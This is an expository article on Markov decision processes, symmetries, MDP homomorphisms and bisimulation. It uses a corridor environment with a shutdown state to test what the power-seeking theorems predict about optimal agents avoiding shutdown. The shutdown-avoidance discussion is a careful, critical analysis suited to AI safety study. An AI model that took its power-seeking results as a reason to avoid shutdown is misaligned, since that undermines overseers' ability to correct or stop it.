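# Environment symmetries and MDP homomorphisms as constraints on predictions about agent behaviour

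## What is a Markov decision process, and what does it mean to predict behaviour from symmetry?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves from its current state to the next. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, not on earlier states or actions. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

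Many environments have symmetries, meaning that some of their states and actions are interchangeable. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) gives the example of tic-tac-toe: a board with a single cross in the top-right corner is equivalent to a board with the cross in any other corner, provided the available moves rotate with the board. Anyone who knows the best replies to one of these positions can rotate them to get the best replies to the other three. We can thus use symmetry to predict behaviour that nobody has computed directly.

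The best-known predictions of this kind in AI safety are about power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Their proofs also rely on symmetry, but in a looser sense than the tic-tac-toe example, and the difference is important.

### States, actions, policies and value

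An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) attaches a reward r(s, a) to each state-action pair. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states alone, which is simpler and enough for most of what follows. In an MDP, the agent can see which state it is in. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) treats MDPs as a special case of a more general model in which the agent gets only partial or noisy observations.

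A policy, usually written π, is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and a stochastic policy gives probabilities over actions in each state. All policies here are stationary, meaning that the rule stays the same at every step.

To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does over time, and there are two common ones. The discounted value of a policy from state s is the expected sum

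V(s) = E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite and gives earlier rewards more weight. In Murphy's illustration, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the immediate reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so that γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 20 steps.

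The other measure is the long-run average reward per step, defined as the limit, as T grows, of the expected total reward over T steps divided by T. Rewards from any finite number of steps do not affect this average.

Multiplying the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average. As γ approaches 1, the weights become more equal and the result approaches the average reward. The 2025 paper *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* uses this to solve average-reward problems through discounted ones.

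An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state, including states the agent will never visit if it follows the policy. A finite MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy and may have several. Zurek and Chen note that such a policy exists for both discounted and average reward.

Much of the argument about symmetry concerns environments whose reward function is unspecified. Turner and colleagues call such an environment a rewardless MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, so it describes what an agent can do without specifying the agent's goal.

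### The corridor example

The running example is a small environment with five states (start, off, corridor, room A and room B) and two actions (left and right). Every move is deterministic.

| State | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| start | off | corridor |
| corridor | room A | room B |
| off | off | off |
| room A | room A | room A |
| room B | room B | room B |

Off (shutdown), room A and room B are absorbing states, which the agent can't leave once it enters. In Murphy's usage, an absorbing state gives no reward because the task is over. In the corridor example, the absorbing states keep giving reward, so an agent in room A receives room A's reward at every later step. If all three gave no reward, the long-run average reward would be zero whatever the agent did.

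Without rewards, the table is a rewardless MDP, and a reward function is a list of five numbers, one for each state. Suppose the reward is 10 in off, 5 in room A, and 0 in room B, start and corridor. An agent that goes left from start receives 0, then 10 at every later step, so its average over T steps is 10(T − 1)/T, which tends to 10. An agent that goes right and then left receives 0, 0, and then 5 at every later step, so its average tends to 5. An agent that goes right twice always receives 0. Under average reward, the optimal move at start is therefore left, into off.

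A complete policy must also specify an action for the corridor. The agent cannot reach off from there, and the better action is left, which leads to room A. The actions in the three absorbing states make no difference. Eight of the 32 deterministic policies (two actions in each of five states) are therefore optimal, and all eight take the agent from start to off, so an optimal agent with this reward function shuts itself down.

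Discounting gives the same answer here. Going to off is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Going to room A takes one step longer and is worth 5γ²/(1 − γ), which is less for any discount rate γ above zero. But the two measures can give different answers. If room A paid 11 instead of 5, it would have the higher average reward, but a discounting agent would go there only if 11γ² exceeded 10γ, which requires γ above 10/11 (about 0.91). An agent with a lower γ would still choose off, because off is closer.

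### Permutations, groups and orbits

The three absorbing states also make a convenient set on which to define the vocabulary of symmetry.

A permutation of a set is a rearrangement that sends each element to an element of the set, with no two sent to the same one. Of the six permutations of the states off, room A and room B, one leaves every state in place, three swap a pair, and two move all three in a cycle.

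A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the collection. *Some observations on the ambivalent role of symmetries in Bayesian inference problems* (Semerjian, 2025) defines it more exactly as a set with an associative rule of combination, a neutral element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The six permutations form a group. The neutral permutation and the swap of the two rooms also form a group by themselves, because swapping twice restores the original order. If we add the swap of off with room A, the three permutations do not form a group, because one swap followed by the other is a three-way cycle, which is not among them.

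A group action is a rule by which the members of a group transform the elements of some set. Applying one transformation and then another must have the same effect as applying the two combined. Permutations of the three absorbing states also act on reward functions, by moving each state's reward to the state that the permutation sends it to. If a permutation sends off to room A, then room A receives whatever reward off had. Start and corridor keep their zero rewards under all six permutations. Here is what each permutation does to the reward function above, and which absorbing state an agent maximising average reward then reaches from start.

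| Permutation | off | room A | room B | Optimal destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 10 | 5 | 0 | off |
| swap off and room A | 5 | 10 | 0 | room A |
| swap off and room B | 0 | 5 | 10 | room B |
| swap room A and room B | 10 | 0 | 5 | off |
| off to A, A to B, B to off | 0 | 10 | 5 | room A |
| off to B, B to A, A to off | 5 | 0 | 10 | room B |

The orbit of an object is everything the group can turn it into. The six rows of rewards are the orbit of the original reward function under the full group. Under the two-element group that only swaps the rooms, the orbit contains only the two rows in which off keeps its reward of 10.

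The stabiliser of an object consists of the transformations that leave it unchanged. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025), a paper on neural networks with built-in symmetries, defines the symmetry of an object precisely as its stabiliser. Only the neutral permutation leaves the rewards 10, 5, 0 unchanged. The rewards 10, 0, 0 have a larger stabiliser, because swapping the two rooms with reward 0 also leaves them unchanged, and a smaller orbit of three. For a finite group, the size of the orbit times the size of the stabiliser equals the size of the group, which here is three times two, or six.

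An invariant function gives the same output when a transformation acts on its input. The highest reward in each row of the table is 10, so "the highest of the three rewards" is invariant. An equivariant function's output transforms along with its input. "The state with the highest reward" is equivariant because if a permutation moves the 10 from off to room B, the answer also moves from off to room B. When two states tie for the highest reward, the set of tied states is still equivariant, but a rule that picks one of them may not be. Semerjian points out that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group does nothing to the outputs.

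Relabelling an environment usually means relabelling both its states and its actions. Baroncini and colleagues work through the example of a ring of three states with left and right moves. Swapping two of the states preserves how the moves work only if left and right are also swapped. Likewise, in the corridor example, swapping the rooms requires swapping left and right in the corridor.

### Three kinds of prediction

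"Symmetry predicts that the agent will avoid shutdown" could mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The prediction could be about an agent whose reward function is known. For the rewards 10, 5, 0, we have already calculated that the agent goes to off. The other five rows of the table describe agents with other goals, so counting them doesn't change the prediction for this one. Symmetry is informative about a known reward function mainly when the function is symmetric. If both rooms give a reward of 5 and off gives 0, swapping the rooms leaves the problem unchanged. The two rooms must then be equally good, and a solution for one also gives a solution for the other, but the symmetry doesn't determine which room a particular agent will enter.

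The sentence could also be about what to expect when the reward function is uncertain. In four of the six rows the optimal agent enters the corridor, and in two it goes to off. Turning that count into a probability requires an assumption about how likely each row is. If all six are equally likely, the chance of the agent entering the corridor is two thirds. If the agent's designers want it to shut down, and there is a 90 per cent chance that they have managed to put the 10 on off, the chance is one tenth. Turner and colleagues accept this. Their "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, and they add that some members may be more likely than others to be specified in practice. They also say, correctly, that their results do not depend on uncertainty, because the results hold for single reward functions as well. But the theorems then describe the orbit of that function, and do not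 change the result calculated for the function itself.

Finally, the prediction could concern repeated training runs. Suppose a hundred runs use the same reward function and differ only in their random starting parameters and in what the agent happens to try. With both rooms paying 5 and off paying 0, the runs might divide evenly between the rooms, or they might all end in room A because the learning algorithm tries left before right. With the rewards 10, 5, 0, some runs might find room A early and never learn that off pays more. These frequencies depend on the training procedure, and facts about optimal policies do not determine them. An argument from symmetry would therefore have to show that the training procedure has the symmetry too. Turner and colleagues restrict their theorems to optimal policies in finite MDPs. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to learned policies but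 leave the proof to future work.

### Which relabellings count

Any such prediction depends on which relabellings the argument may use. A strict rule allows only automorphisms, the relabellings that leave every transition probability unchanged. Swapping room A with room B, and left with right in the corridor, is an automorphism. Swapping off with room A is not, because off is one step from start and room A is two. The power-seeking theorems use a looser rule, which allows rewards to be rearranged among states even when rearranging the states the same way would change the transition probabilities.

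The choice between discounted and average reward can change which symmetries we can use to predict behaviour. Suppose off pays 10, room A 11 and room B 0, and γ is 0.9. Off is then worth 90 from start and room A 89.1, so the agent goes to off. If we exchange the rewards of off and room A, off is worth 99 and room A 81, so the agent still goes to off. If the optimal destination were equivariant under this exchange, the agent would have switched to room A. Under average reward it is equivariant, since the agent chooses room A before the exchange and off after it. The optimal destination is also equivariant under exchanging the two rooms, with either measure and at every discount rate, but we can't use that symmetry to predict whether the agent will choose off.

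So the loose rule applies to the question that matters to people worried about shutdown, but its conclusions hold only under further conditions. The strict rule needs fewer conditions but may not apply to that question. Which relabellings may an argument from symmetry to behaviour use, and what follows from each choice?

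## Which transformations preserve an environment's transitions, and what do they prove about optimal policies?

Automorphisms, the relabellings that the strict rule allows, are one kind of MDP homomorphism. An MDP homomorphism can merge states as well as rename them, provided that the resulting environment has matching rewards and transition probabilities. In *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ravindran and Barto (2001) adapted the idea from finite automata theory, where a homomorphism is a map from one machine to another that preserves transitions and outputs.

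### Homomorphisms and automorphisms

A homomorphism from an MDP M to an MDP M′ consists of a state map f, which sends each state of M to a state of M′, and an action map gₛ for each state s, which sends the actions available in s to the actions available in f(s). All these maps are surjective, meaning that every state and action of M′ is the image of something in M. For all states s and s′ and every action a, they must satisfy a reward equation and a transition equation:

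r′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = r(s, a)

P′(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a), summed over all s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

Under the reward equation, a state-action pair and its image have the same reward. Under the transition equation, the probability of reaching a state of M′ is the total probability of reaching the states of M that f maps to it.

The action map may differ from state to state. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, regards this as a key innovation of the definition, since earlier methods could merge two states only if each action had the same effect in both. The corridor example needs a state-dependent map because swapping the rooms means exchanging left and right only in the corridor. At start, the same exchange would map the action that leads to off onto the action that leads to the corridor.

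If f and all the action maps are one-to-one, the homomorphism merges no states or actions, and the sum in the transition equation has only one term. Ravindran and Barto call such a map an isomorphism, or an automorphism if it maps an MDP to itself. Their automorphisms preserve rewards as well as transitions. Here an automorphism need not preserve rewards, so theirs form the stabiliser of the reward function within the automorphism group of the rewardless MDP.

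### A gridworld with four states

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) illustrates the definition with a two-by-two grid. The squares are s1 = (0, 0), s2 = (0, 1), s3 = (1, 0) and s4 = (1, 1), and only s4, the goal, gives a reward. Moving up raises the first coordinate, and moving right raises the second. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

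The reflection sends (x, y) to (y, x), which swaps s2 with s3 and leaves s1 and s4 in place. It also swaps the action up with right and down with left. The grid has 16 state-action pairs, and the reflection matches them up as follows.

| Pair | Leads to | Reflected pair | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, up | s3 | s1, right | s2 |
| s1, down | s1 | s1, left | s1 |
| s2, up | s4 | s3, right | s4 |
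| s2, right | s2 | s3, up | s3 |
| s2, down | s2 | s3, left | s3 |
| s2, left | s1 | s3, down | s1 |
| s4, up | s4 | s4, right | s4 |
| s4, down | s2 | s4, left | s3 |

In every row, the state in the last column is the reflection of the state in the second column, so the reflection preserves the transitions. It also preserves the rewards, because it leaves the goal in place.

Merging each state with its reflection leaves three states: s1, the merged state {s2, s3}, and s4. Merging the state-action pairs row by row leaves eight of the 16 pairs. In the resulting quotient MDP, the agent can move towards the goal from s1, move to the goal or back to s1 from {s2, s3}, and leave the goal from s4. The other four actions run into a wall. Two of these belong to {s2, s3} and have the same effect, so a homomorphism can merge them too, which leaves seven pairs.

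If we remove the reward, the grid has more automorphisms. The square's rotations and other reflections also preserve the moves, which makes eight rearrangements of the states in total. Only the identity and the reflection across the diagonal through the goal keep the goal in its corner. The orbit of the reward function therefore has eight divided by two, or four, members, one for each corner.

### The automorphisms of the corridor example

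The corridor example has less symmetry. An automorphism must send absorbing states to absorbing states, so it either leaves start and corridor in place or swaps them. It can't swap them, because both actions in the corridor lead to absorbing states and only one action at start does. Off must also stay in place, because it is the only absorbing state the agent can reach from start in one step. Only the two rooms can be swapped, and we have seen that swapping them is an automorphism.

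Swapping the rooms is thus the only non-trivial rearrangement of states that preserves the transitions. There are 16 automorphisms if we also count relabelings of actions. Left and right do the same thing in each of the three absorbing states, so exchanging their labels there doesn't affect where the agent goes.

The swap also preserves the rewards if the two rooms have the same reward. It doesn't if the rewards are 10 for off, 5 for room A and 0 for room B. In either case the swap maps off to itself, so no automorphism lets us infer a fact about shutdown from a fact about a room.

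### Equivalent pairs have equal optimal values

Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected discounted reward that an agent can obtain if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, and let Q′ be the same quantity in the homomorphic image. Ravindran and Barto prove that

Q(s, a) = Q′(f(s), gₛ(a)).

Their proof is an induction on value iteration, a method that computes Q by looking further and further ahead. Let Qₘ(s, a) be the best expected discounted reward when the agent collects the reward for the present step and for m more steps. Then Q₀(s, a) = r(s, a), and for larger m

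Qₘ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₘ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and Vₘ₋₁(s′) is the largest value of Qₘ₋₁(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available in s′.

For m = 0, the claim is the reward equation. Suppose it holds for m − 1. Two states with the same image must then have the same Vₘ₋₁, because their actions map onto the same set of actions in M′ and corresponding actions have equal values. We can therefore group the next states by their image and factor Vₘ₋₁ out of each group's sum. By the transition equation, the remaining probabilities in each group add up to a transition probability of M′. Replacing r with r′ then gives the formula for Q′ₘ. The rewards that Qₘ leaves out are bounded and have a weight of at most γ to the power m + 1, so their contribution shrinks to zero as m grows, and the equality holds in the limit.

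Any two state-action pairs with the same image therefore have the same optimal value. In the gridworld, going up from s2 has the same optimal value as going right from s3, whatever the discount rate.

Zinkevich and Balch had already proved this for symmetries in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications* (2001). Ravindran reports that they showed that a symmetric MDP has symmetric optimal action values, and that they proposed copying learned values between symmetric state-action pairs so that an agent needs less experience. They defined symmetries using equivalence relations on state-action pairs, without groups. Ravindran and Barto describe those symmetries as a special case of their own definition. Their proof by induction follows an earlier one by Givan, Dean and Greig for bisimulation, a narrower equivalence that compares only actions with the same name.

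For reward-preserving automorphisms there is a shorter proof, which *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over a′, and with discounting this equation has only one bounded solution. Relabelling all the states and actions by a reward-preserving automorphism leaves the equation as it was. The relabelled values therefore solve the same equation, and so they must equal the original ones. Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, arrive at the same result by showing that relabelling a value function and then applying one step of value iteration gives the same answer as doing these in the opposite order.

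### Permuting the reward permutes the optimal policies

An automorphism that changes the rewards is still useful, because it relates the solutions of two different problems. Let φ be an automorphism of the rewardless MDP, with state map f and action maps gₛ. For any reward function r, define a new reward function φr by moving each pair's reward to its image:

(φr)(f(s), gₛ(a)) = r(s, a).

Then φ is an isomorphism from the environment with reward r to the same environment with reward φr, since the transition equation holds by assumption and the reward equation by construction. By the result on equal values, action a is optimal in s under r exactly when gₛ(a) is optimal in f(s) under φr. So if π is optimal for r, the relabelled policy, which takes gₛ(a) in f(s) with the probability that π takes a in s, is optimal for φr. Applying the inverse of φ proves the converse. The automorphism φ therefore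 maps the optimal policies for r one-to-one onto the optimal policies for φr.

Ravindran and Barto give the example of a square gridworld of 25 states with the goal in the north-east corner. If the goal moves to the south-east corner, flipping the grid top to bottom and swapping the north and south actions turns a solution of the old problem into a solution of the new one. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by making the goal part of the state. A transformation that moves the agent and the goal together then preserves the rewards of the enlarged MDP, so the usual theorem for reward-preserving symmetries applies.

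In the corridor example, swapping the rooms turns the rewards 10, 5, 0 into 10, 0, 5. The eight optimal policies for the original rewards go left at start and left in the corridor. The swap maps them to the eight optimal policies for the new rewards, which go left at start and right in the corridor. More generally, exchanging the two rooms' rewards never changes which moves are optimal at start, so the agent's choice between shutdown and the corridor can depend on the size of those rewards but not on which room has which.

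This holds under average reward too. An automorphism turns every history into an equally likely history with the same sequence of rewards, so π under r scores the same as the relabelled policy under φr on any measure that depends only on that sequence. Exchanging the rewards of off and room A doesn't guarantee this, which is why it could leave the agent's destination unchanged when γ was 0.9.

### Lifting a policy from the quotient

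A homomorphism that merges states has no inverse, but we can still solve the smaller problem and carry the solution back to the original MDP. Ravindran and Barto call this lifting. To lift a policy π′ for the image M′, we take the probability that π′ gives to each action a′ in state f(s) and divide it equally among the actions of s that map to a′. In an example in Ravindran's thesis, one state of the image has a single action, which π′ must take with probability 1. Two actions in a state of the original MDP map to that action, so each gets a probability of one half.

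If π′ is optimal for M′, the lifted policy is optimal for M. Any action the lifted policy might take in s has an image that is optimal in f(s). By the result on equal values, the action is worth as much as its image, and the best action in s is worth as much as the best action in f(s). So the action is optimal in s.

In the gridworld, the optimal policy for the quotient moves towards the goal from s1 and then to the goal from {s2, s3}. Lifting it gives a policy that goes up from s2, right from s3, and up or right with equal probability from s1. Ravindran points out that the equal split only serves to make the lifted policy unique, and a policy that always goes up from s1 is just as good.

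### Ties and equivariant policies

The reflection leaves the policy with equal probabilities unchanged, so that policy is equivariant. But it turns the policy that always goes up from s1 into one that always goes right. The always-up and always-right policies are both optimal, but neither is equivariant.

A finite MDP with reward-preserving automorphisms always has at least one equivariant optimal policy. One such policy gives equal probability to all the optimal actions in each state. A reward-preserving automorphism that sends state s to f(s) maps the optimal actions in s one-to-one onto the optimal actions in f(s), so each action has the same probability as its image.

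But there may be no deterministic equivariant policy. The reflection leaves s1 in place and maps each of the four actions to a different one, so a deterministic policy and its reflection take different actions in s1. Likewise, when both rooms in the corridor give a reward of 5, the only equivariant choice is to go left or right with equal probability.

Researchers are often careless about this. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* and *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) state that the optimal policy is equivariant, which is true if each state has only one optimal action or if the claim is about the whole set of optimal policies. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) and Zhen and colleagues go further and assert that a deterministic equivariant optimal policy exists, but the 2×2 gridworld is a counterexample.

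Zhen and colleagues work with continuous actions, where a reflection usually leaves a neutral action, such as applying no force, unchanged. But the neutral action may be a bad one. Suppose there is one state, the action is a force a between −1 and 1, and the reward is a². Reflection turns a into −a and preserves the reward. The optimal actions are −1 and 1, but the only action that reflection leaves unchanged is 0, which gives the lowest reward.

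For a finite MDP and a group of reward-preserving automorphisms, a deterministic equivariant optimal policy exists exactly when every state has an optimal action that is left unchanged by every automorphism in the group that leaves the state unchanged. If so, we can choose such an action for one state in each orbit and use the automorphisms to carry it to the other states. Two automorphisms that carry the chosen state to the same state will then also carry its action to the same action. The stochastic half of the theorem by Zhen and colleagues holds without this condition in the finite case.

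### Merging states that no symmetry relates

The results on equal values and lifting hold for all homomorphisms, including those that don't come from symmetries. Ravindran's thesis has a small example with symmetries. From a state S, the only action leads to A, B or C with probability one third each. From any of these, the only action earns a reward of 1 and leads to an absorbing state G. All six permutations of A, B and C are reward-preserving automorphisms, and merging the three states gives a chain from S through a single state D to G.

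If the three probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, only the identity permutation preserves the transitions, so the symmetry group is trivial. The environment still reduces to the same chain, because the transition equation concerns only the total probability of reaching A, B or C, which is still 1. An automorphism must also match the probability of reaching each state separately.

Suppose we alter the corridor example the same way so that left in the corridor leads to room A with probability 0.9 and to room B otherwise, and right leads to room B with probability 0.7 and to room A otherwise. Swapping the rooms is no longer an automorphism. If both rooms give a reward of 5, a homomorphism can still merge them, so left and right in the corridor are still equally good.

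However, this merger depends on the rewards. If room A gives a reward of 5 and room B gives 0, the rooms no longer merge. Since there is also no automorphism, we can't find the optimal policy for the swapped rewards by relabelling the original one. The two problems have different values, because the agent can reach room A with probability 0.9 but room B with probability only 0.7. So homomorphisms can simplify more environments than automorphisms can, but we need an automorphism to transfer a conclusion from one reward function to a permuted version of it.

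### The cost of finding symmetries

The smaller family of maps appears to be harder to search than the larger one. Ravindran gives a simple procedure for finding the smallest homomorphic image. It groups state-action pairs with the same reward into blocks, then splits any block whose members have different probabilities of moving into some class of states, until no such block is left.

In the original corridor example, suppose both rooms pay 5 and everything else pays 0. At first, the procedure can only separate the rooms from the other three states. Then it separates the corridor, because the agent can enter a room from there in one step, and finally it separates start from off, because only start leads to the corridor. The two rooms stay in the same block. The running time grows with the square of the number of final blocks and in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, if checking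 which block a pair belongs to is quick. This check isn't always quick, and Ravindran notes that finding the smallest image is NP-complete if the MDP describes its states by true-or-false features and the blocks by logical formulas.

An automorphism must match each state with its own counterpart, not just group states into blocks, and the matches must together preserve the environment's transitions. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the reward-preserving automorphisms of an MDP is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. A polynomial-time algorithm for either problem would give one for the other, but none was known for graph isomorphism in 2008.

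Half of the proof is easy, since any directed graph can serve as a very simple MDP. For the other half, Narayanamurthy and Ravindran turn an MDP into a graph with the states as nodes. For each pair of states, they list the probabilities and rewards of the actions that connect them, sort the lists so that the names of the actions don't matter, and combine them into a single edge weight. An ordinary graph program can then find the symmetries of this graph. The last step is to recover the action maps. A single state map may allow a factorial number of these, so it had been unclear whether the problem was harder than graph isomorphism. They avoid listing every possibility by storing which groups of actions can map to which.

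Their experiments also show that intuitions about symmetry can be unreliable. In one test, the agent controlled the attacker in a game of grid soccer against a defender that moved at random. They expected the pitch to have a mirror symmetry, but the program found none, because a collision between the players reset the game to a fixed position that was not its own mirror image. When they changed the reset to choose between that position and its mirror image with equal probability, the symmetry appeared. The program also found symmetries they hadn't thought of. For instance, moving into an adjacent wall has the same effect as standing still, so the two actions are interchangeable there.

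In a plain gridworld, searching for symmetries used up almost half the time the smaller model saved. Even so, the method doubled the size of the largest grid solvable in a given time.

### From strict to loose

The table lists the transformations that an argument from symmetry might use, from the strictest to the loosest, with the rewards 10, 5, 0 in the corridor example.

| Transformation | What it must preserve | In the corridor example | What follows for optimal policies |
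|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-preserving automorphism | all transitions and rewards | no rearrangement of states except the neutral one | it maps the set of optimal policies to itself |
| Automorphism of the rewardless MDP | all transitions | the swap of the two rooms | it maps optimal policies for one reward function to optimal policies for the permuted one |
| Partial match between regions | transitions inside the regions | off matches room A, since the agent stays put in both | a solution for one region works in the other if the rewards and exits also match |
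| Arbitrary permutation of states | nothing | all 120 rearrangements of the five states | nothing without further conditions |

Partial matches are useful when an environment contains similar parts in different surroundings. In an example from Ravindran's thesis, an agent has to collect an object from each of several similar rooms in a building. Partial homomorphisms map the rooms to one model room and replace everything outside with an absorbing state, so the agent can learn one routine for getting the object and leaving, and use it in every room. But the match does not determine whether the agent should enter a given room, because that depends on the route and on what else is available. Off and room A match in this weak sense, so their match does not determine whether the agent should enter off, which is the question about shutdown. The power-seeking theorems permute rewards as in the last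 row of the table and add further conditions.

Potential-based reward shaping doesn't belong in this ordering. It changes the rewards without relabelling any states or actions, and it leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. Baroncini and colleagues trace it to work by Ng and colleagues. Choose any number δ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) δ(s′) − δ(s).

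The value of every policy from state s then falls by exactly δ(s). Since all policies lose the same amount, their ranking doesn't change.

However, shaping can hide a symmetry. Suppose both rooms give a reward of 5 per step, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. If shaping assigns room A a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0, going left in the corridor gives 9 immediately and then 4 per step in room A, while going right still gives 0 and then 5 per step in room B. Both directions still have a discounted return of 45 and the optimal policies are unchanged, but swapping the rooms no longer preserves the rewards. Baroncini and colleagues prove that shaping keeps the symmetries of an MDP only if the potential is invariant under them. An environment can therefore have a symmetric set of optimal policies even when its rewards are not symmetric.

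## When can states be merged without a symmetry, and what does merging preserve?

A homomorphism can merge states that no symmetry relates, and one method for finding such states is older than the homomorphism framework. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) took an algorithm that simplifies automata and adapted it to MDPs. Ravindran's procedure for finding the smallest homomorphic image extends their method from states to state-action pairs.

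### Bisimulation and partition refinement

Dean and Givan's algorithm is based on bisimulation, which Givan, Dean and Greig developed further in 2003. A bisimulation divides the states into blocks so that, for each action, any two states in the same block give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each block. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same block.

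Dean and Givan's algorithm starts with blocks of states that have equal rewards. A block is stable if, for every action and every block B, all its states have the same probability of moving into B. If a block is unstable, the algorithm splits it into smaller blocks whose states have the same probabilities of moving into B, then checks again. Here is a run on the corridor example with a reward of 5 in room A and 0 everywhere else.

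| Blocks | Difference found |
|---|---|
| {room A}, {start, off, corridor, room B} | left leads to room A from the corridor only |
| {room A}, {corridor}, {start, off, room B} | right leads to the corridor from start only |
| {room A}, {corridor}, {start}, {off, room B} | none |

The algorithm stops after two splits, with off and room B in the same block. Both states are absorbing and give zero reward, so they are interchangeable for an agent with this reward function, even though no automorphism relates them.

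The algorithm never separates two states that belong together in the coarsest bisimulation. Such states have the same probability of moving into each of the bisimulation's blocks. Every block B that appears during the run is a union of those blocks, so the two states also have the same probability of moving into B, and the algorithm doesn't split them. Dean and Givan add that a cruder procedure, which splits more than necessary, still produces a correct but larger model. A model that merges too many states is not guaranteed to be correct.

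Merging can greatly reduce the number of states when each state is a combination of features. In one of Dean and Givan's examples, three true-or-false features A, B and C make eight states, and only A affects the reward. Because C never matters and B matters only while A is false, the algorithm merges the eight states into three blocks: A true, A false with B true, and A false with B false.

### Mirror images with differently named actions

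Bisimulation compares each action only with the action of the same name, so it misses most mirror symmetries. In the earlier two-by-two grid, with the goal in s4, the first blocks are {s4} and {s1, s2, s3}. Going up leads to the goal from s2 but not from s1 or s3, so s2 splits off. Going right leads to the goal from s3 but not from s1, so those two also separate. Each state ends up in its own block, although a homomorphism merges s2 with s3.

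*Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden) fixes this with lax bisimulation. Every action in either state must have a counterpart in the other with the same reward and the same probability of moving to each block, even if the two actions have different names. The paper proves that two states are laxly bisimilar exactly when some MDP homomorphism merges them. In its example, a cross-shaped maze has a centre square and four arms of six squares each. No two of the 25 squares are bisimilar, but the natural reduction under lax bisimulation has seven states, one for the centre and one for each distance from it.

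### Keeping less than the model

If an agent only needs to act well, merging states doesn't have to preserve every transition probability. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges the ways of merging states in a hierarchy. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises this hierarchy and the main results. Q-learning, in the last column, is a standard algorithm that estimates optimal action values from experience.

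| What merged states have in common | What the merged model predicts | Is planning in it safe? | Is Q-learning in it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards and block transitions | rewards and blocks visited, for any policy that treats merged states alike | yes | yes |
| action values under every policy | the value of any such policy | yes | yes |
| optimal action values | the value of optimal play and the cost of a single mistake | yes | yes |
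| an optimal action and its value | an optimal action and its value | yes | the resulting policy is optimal, but the values may not settle unless the learner's behaviour stays fixed |
| an optimal action | nothing reliably | no | no |

The top row is the bisimulation condition. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) treats the top row's condition and bisimulation as equivalent, but the 2025 paper *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* says that bisimulation allows coarser merging. The two are equivalent under the definition used here, so the later paper presumably uses a broader definition of bisimulation.

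Predicting where an agent will end up requires the kind of merging in the top row. Suppose every action in one state leads to a room that gives a reward of 5, while every action in another leads with equal probability to a room that gives 0 or a room that gives 10. If the agent can't leave any of these rooms, the two states have the same action values under every policy. A model that merges them predicts the right values but the wrong probability of ending in each room.

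A grid example from Walsh and colleagues shows how the lower rows differ. The agent has a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter, and the colour and counter each have d possible values. One action changes the colour and carries a larger penalty the higher the colour is. This action is never optimal, but its value depends on the colour, so a merger that preserves all optimal action values must keep the colour. A merger that preserves only the best action and its value can keep just the position. X alone is enough to determine the best action, but an agent that plans with X alone gets a suboptimal policy.

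Jong and Stone explain the appeal of merging states by their optimal actions (the last row). It requires a learned policy but no model of the environment, and whether two states can be merged doesn't depend on how the others are merged. Problems arise when an agent uses the merged states to work out a policy from scratch.

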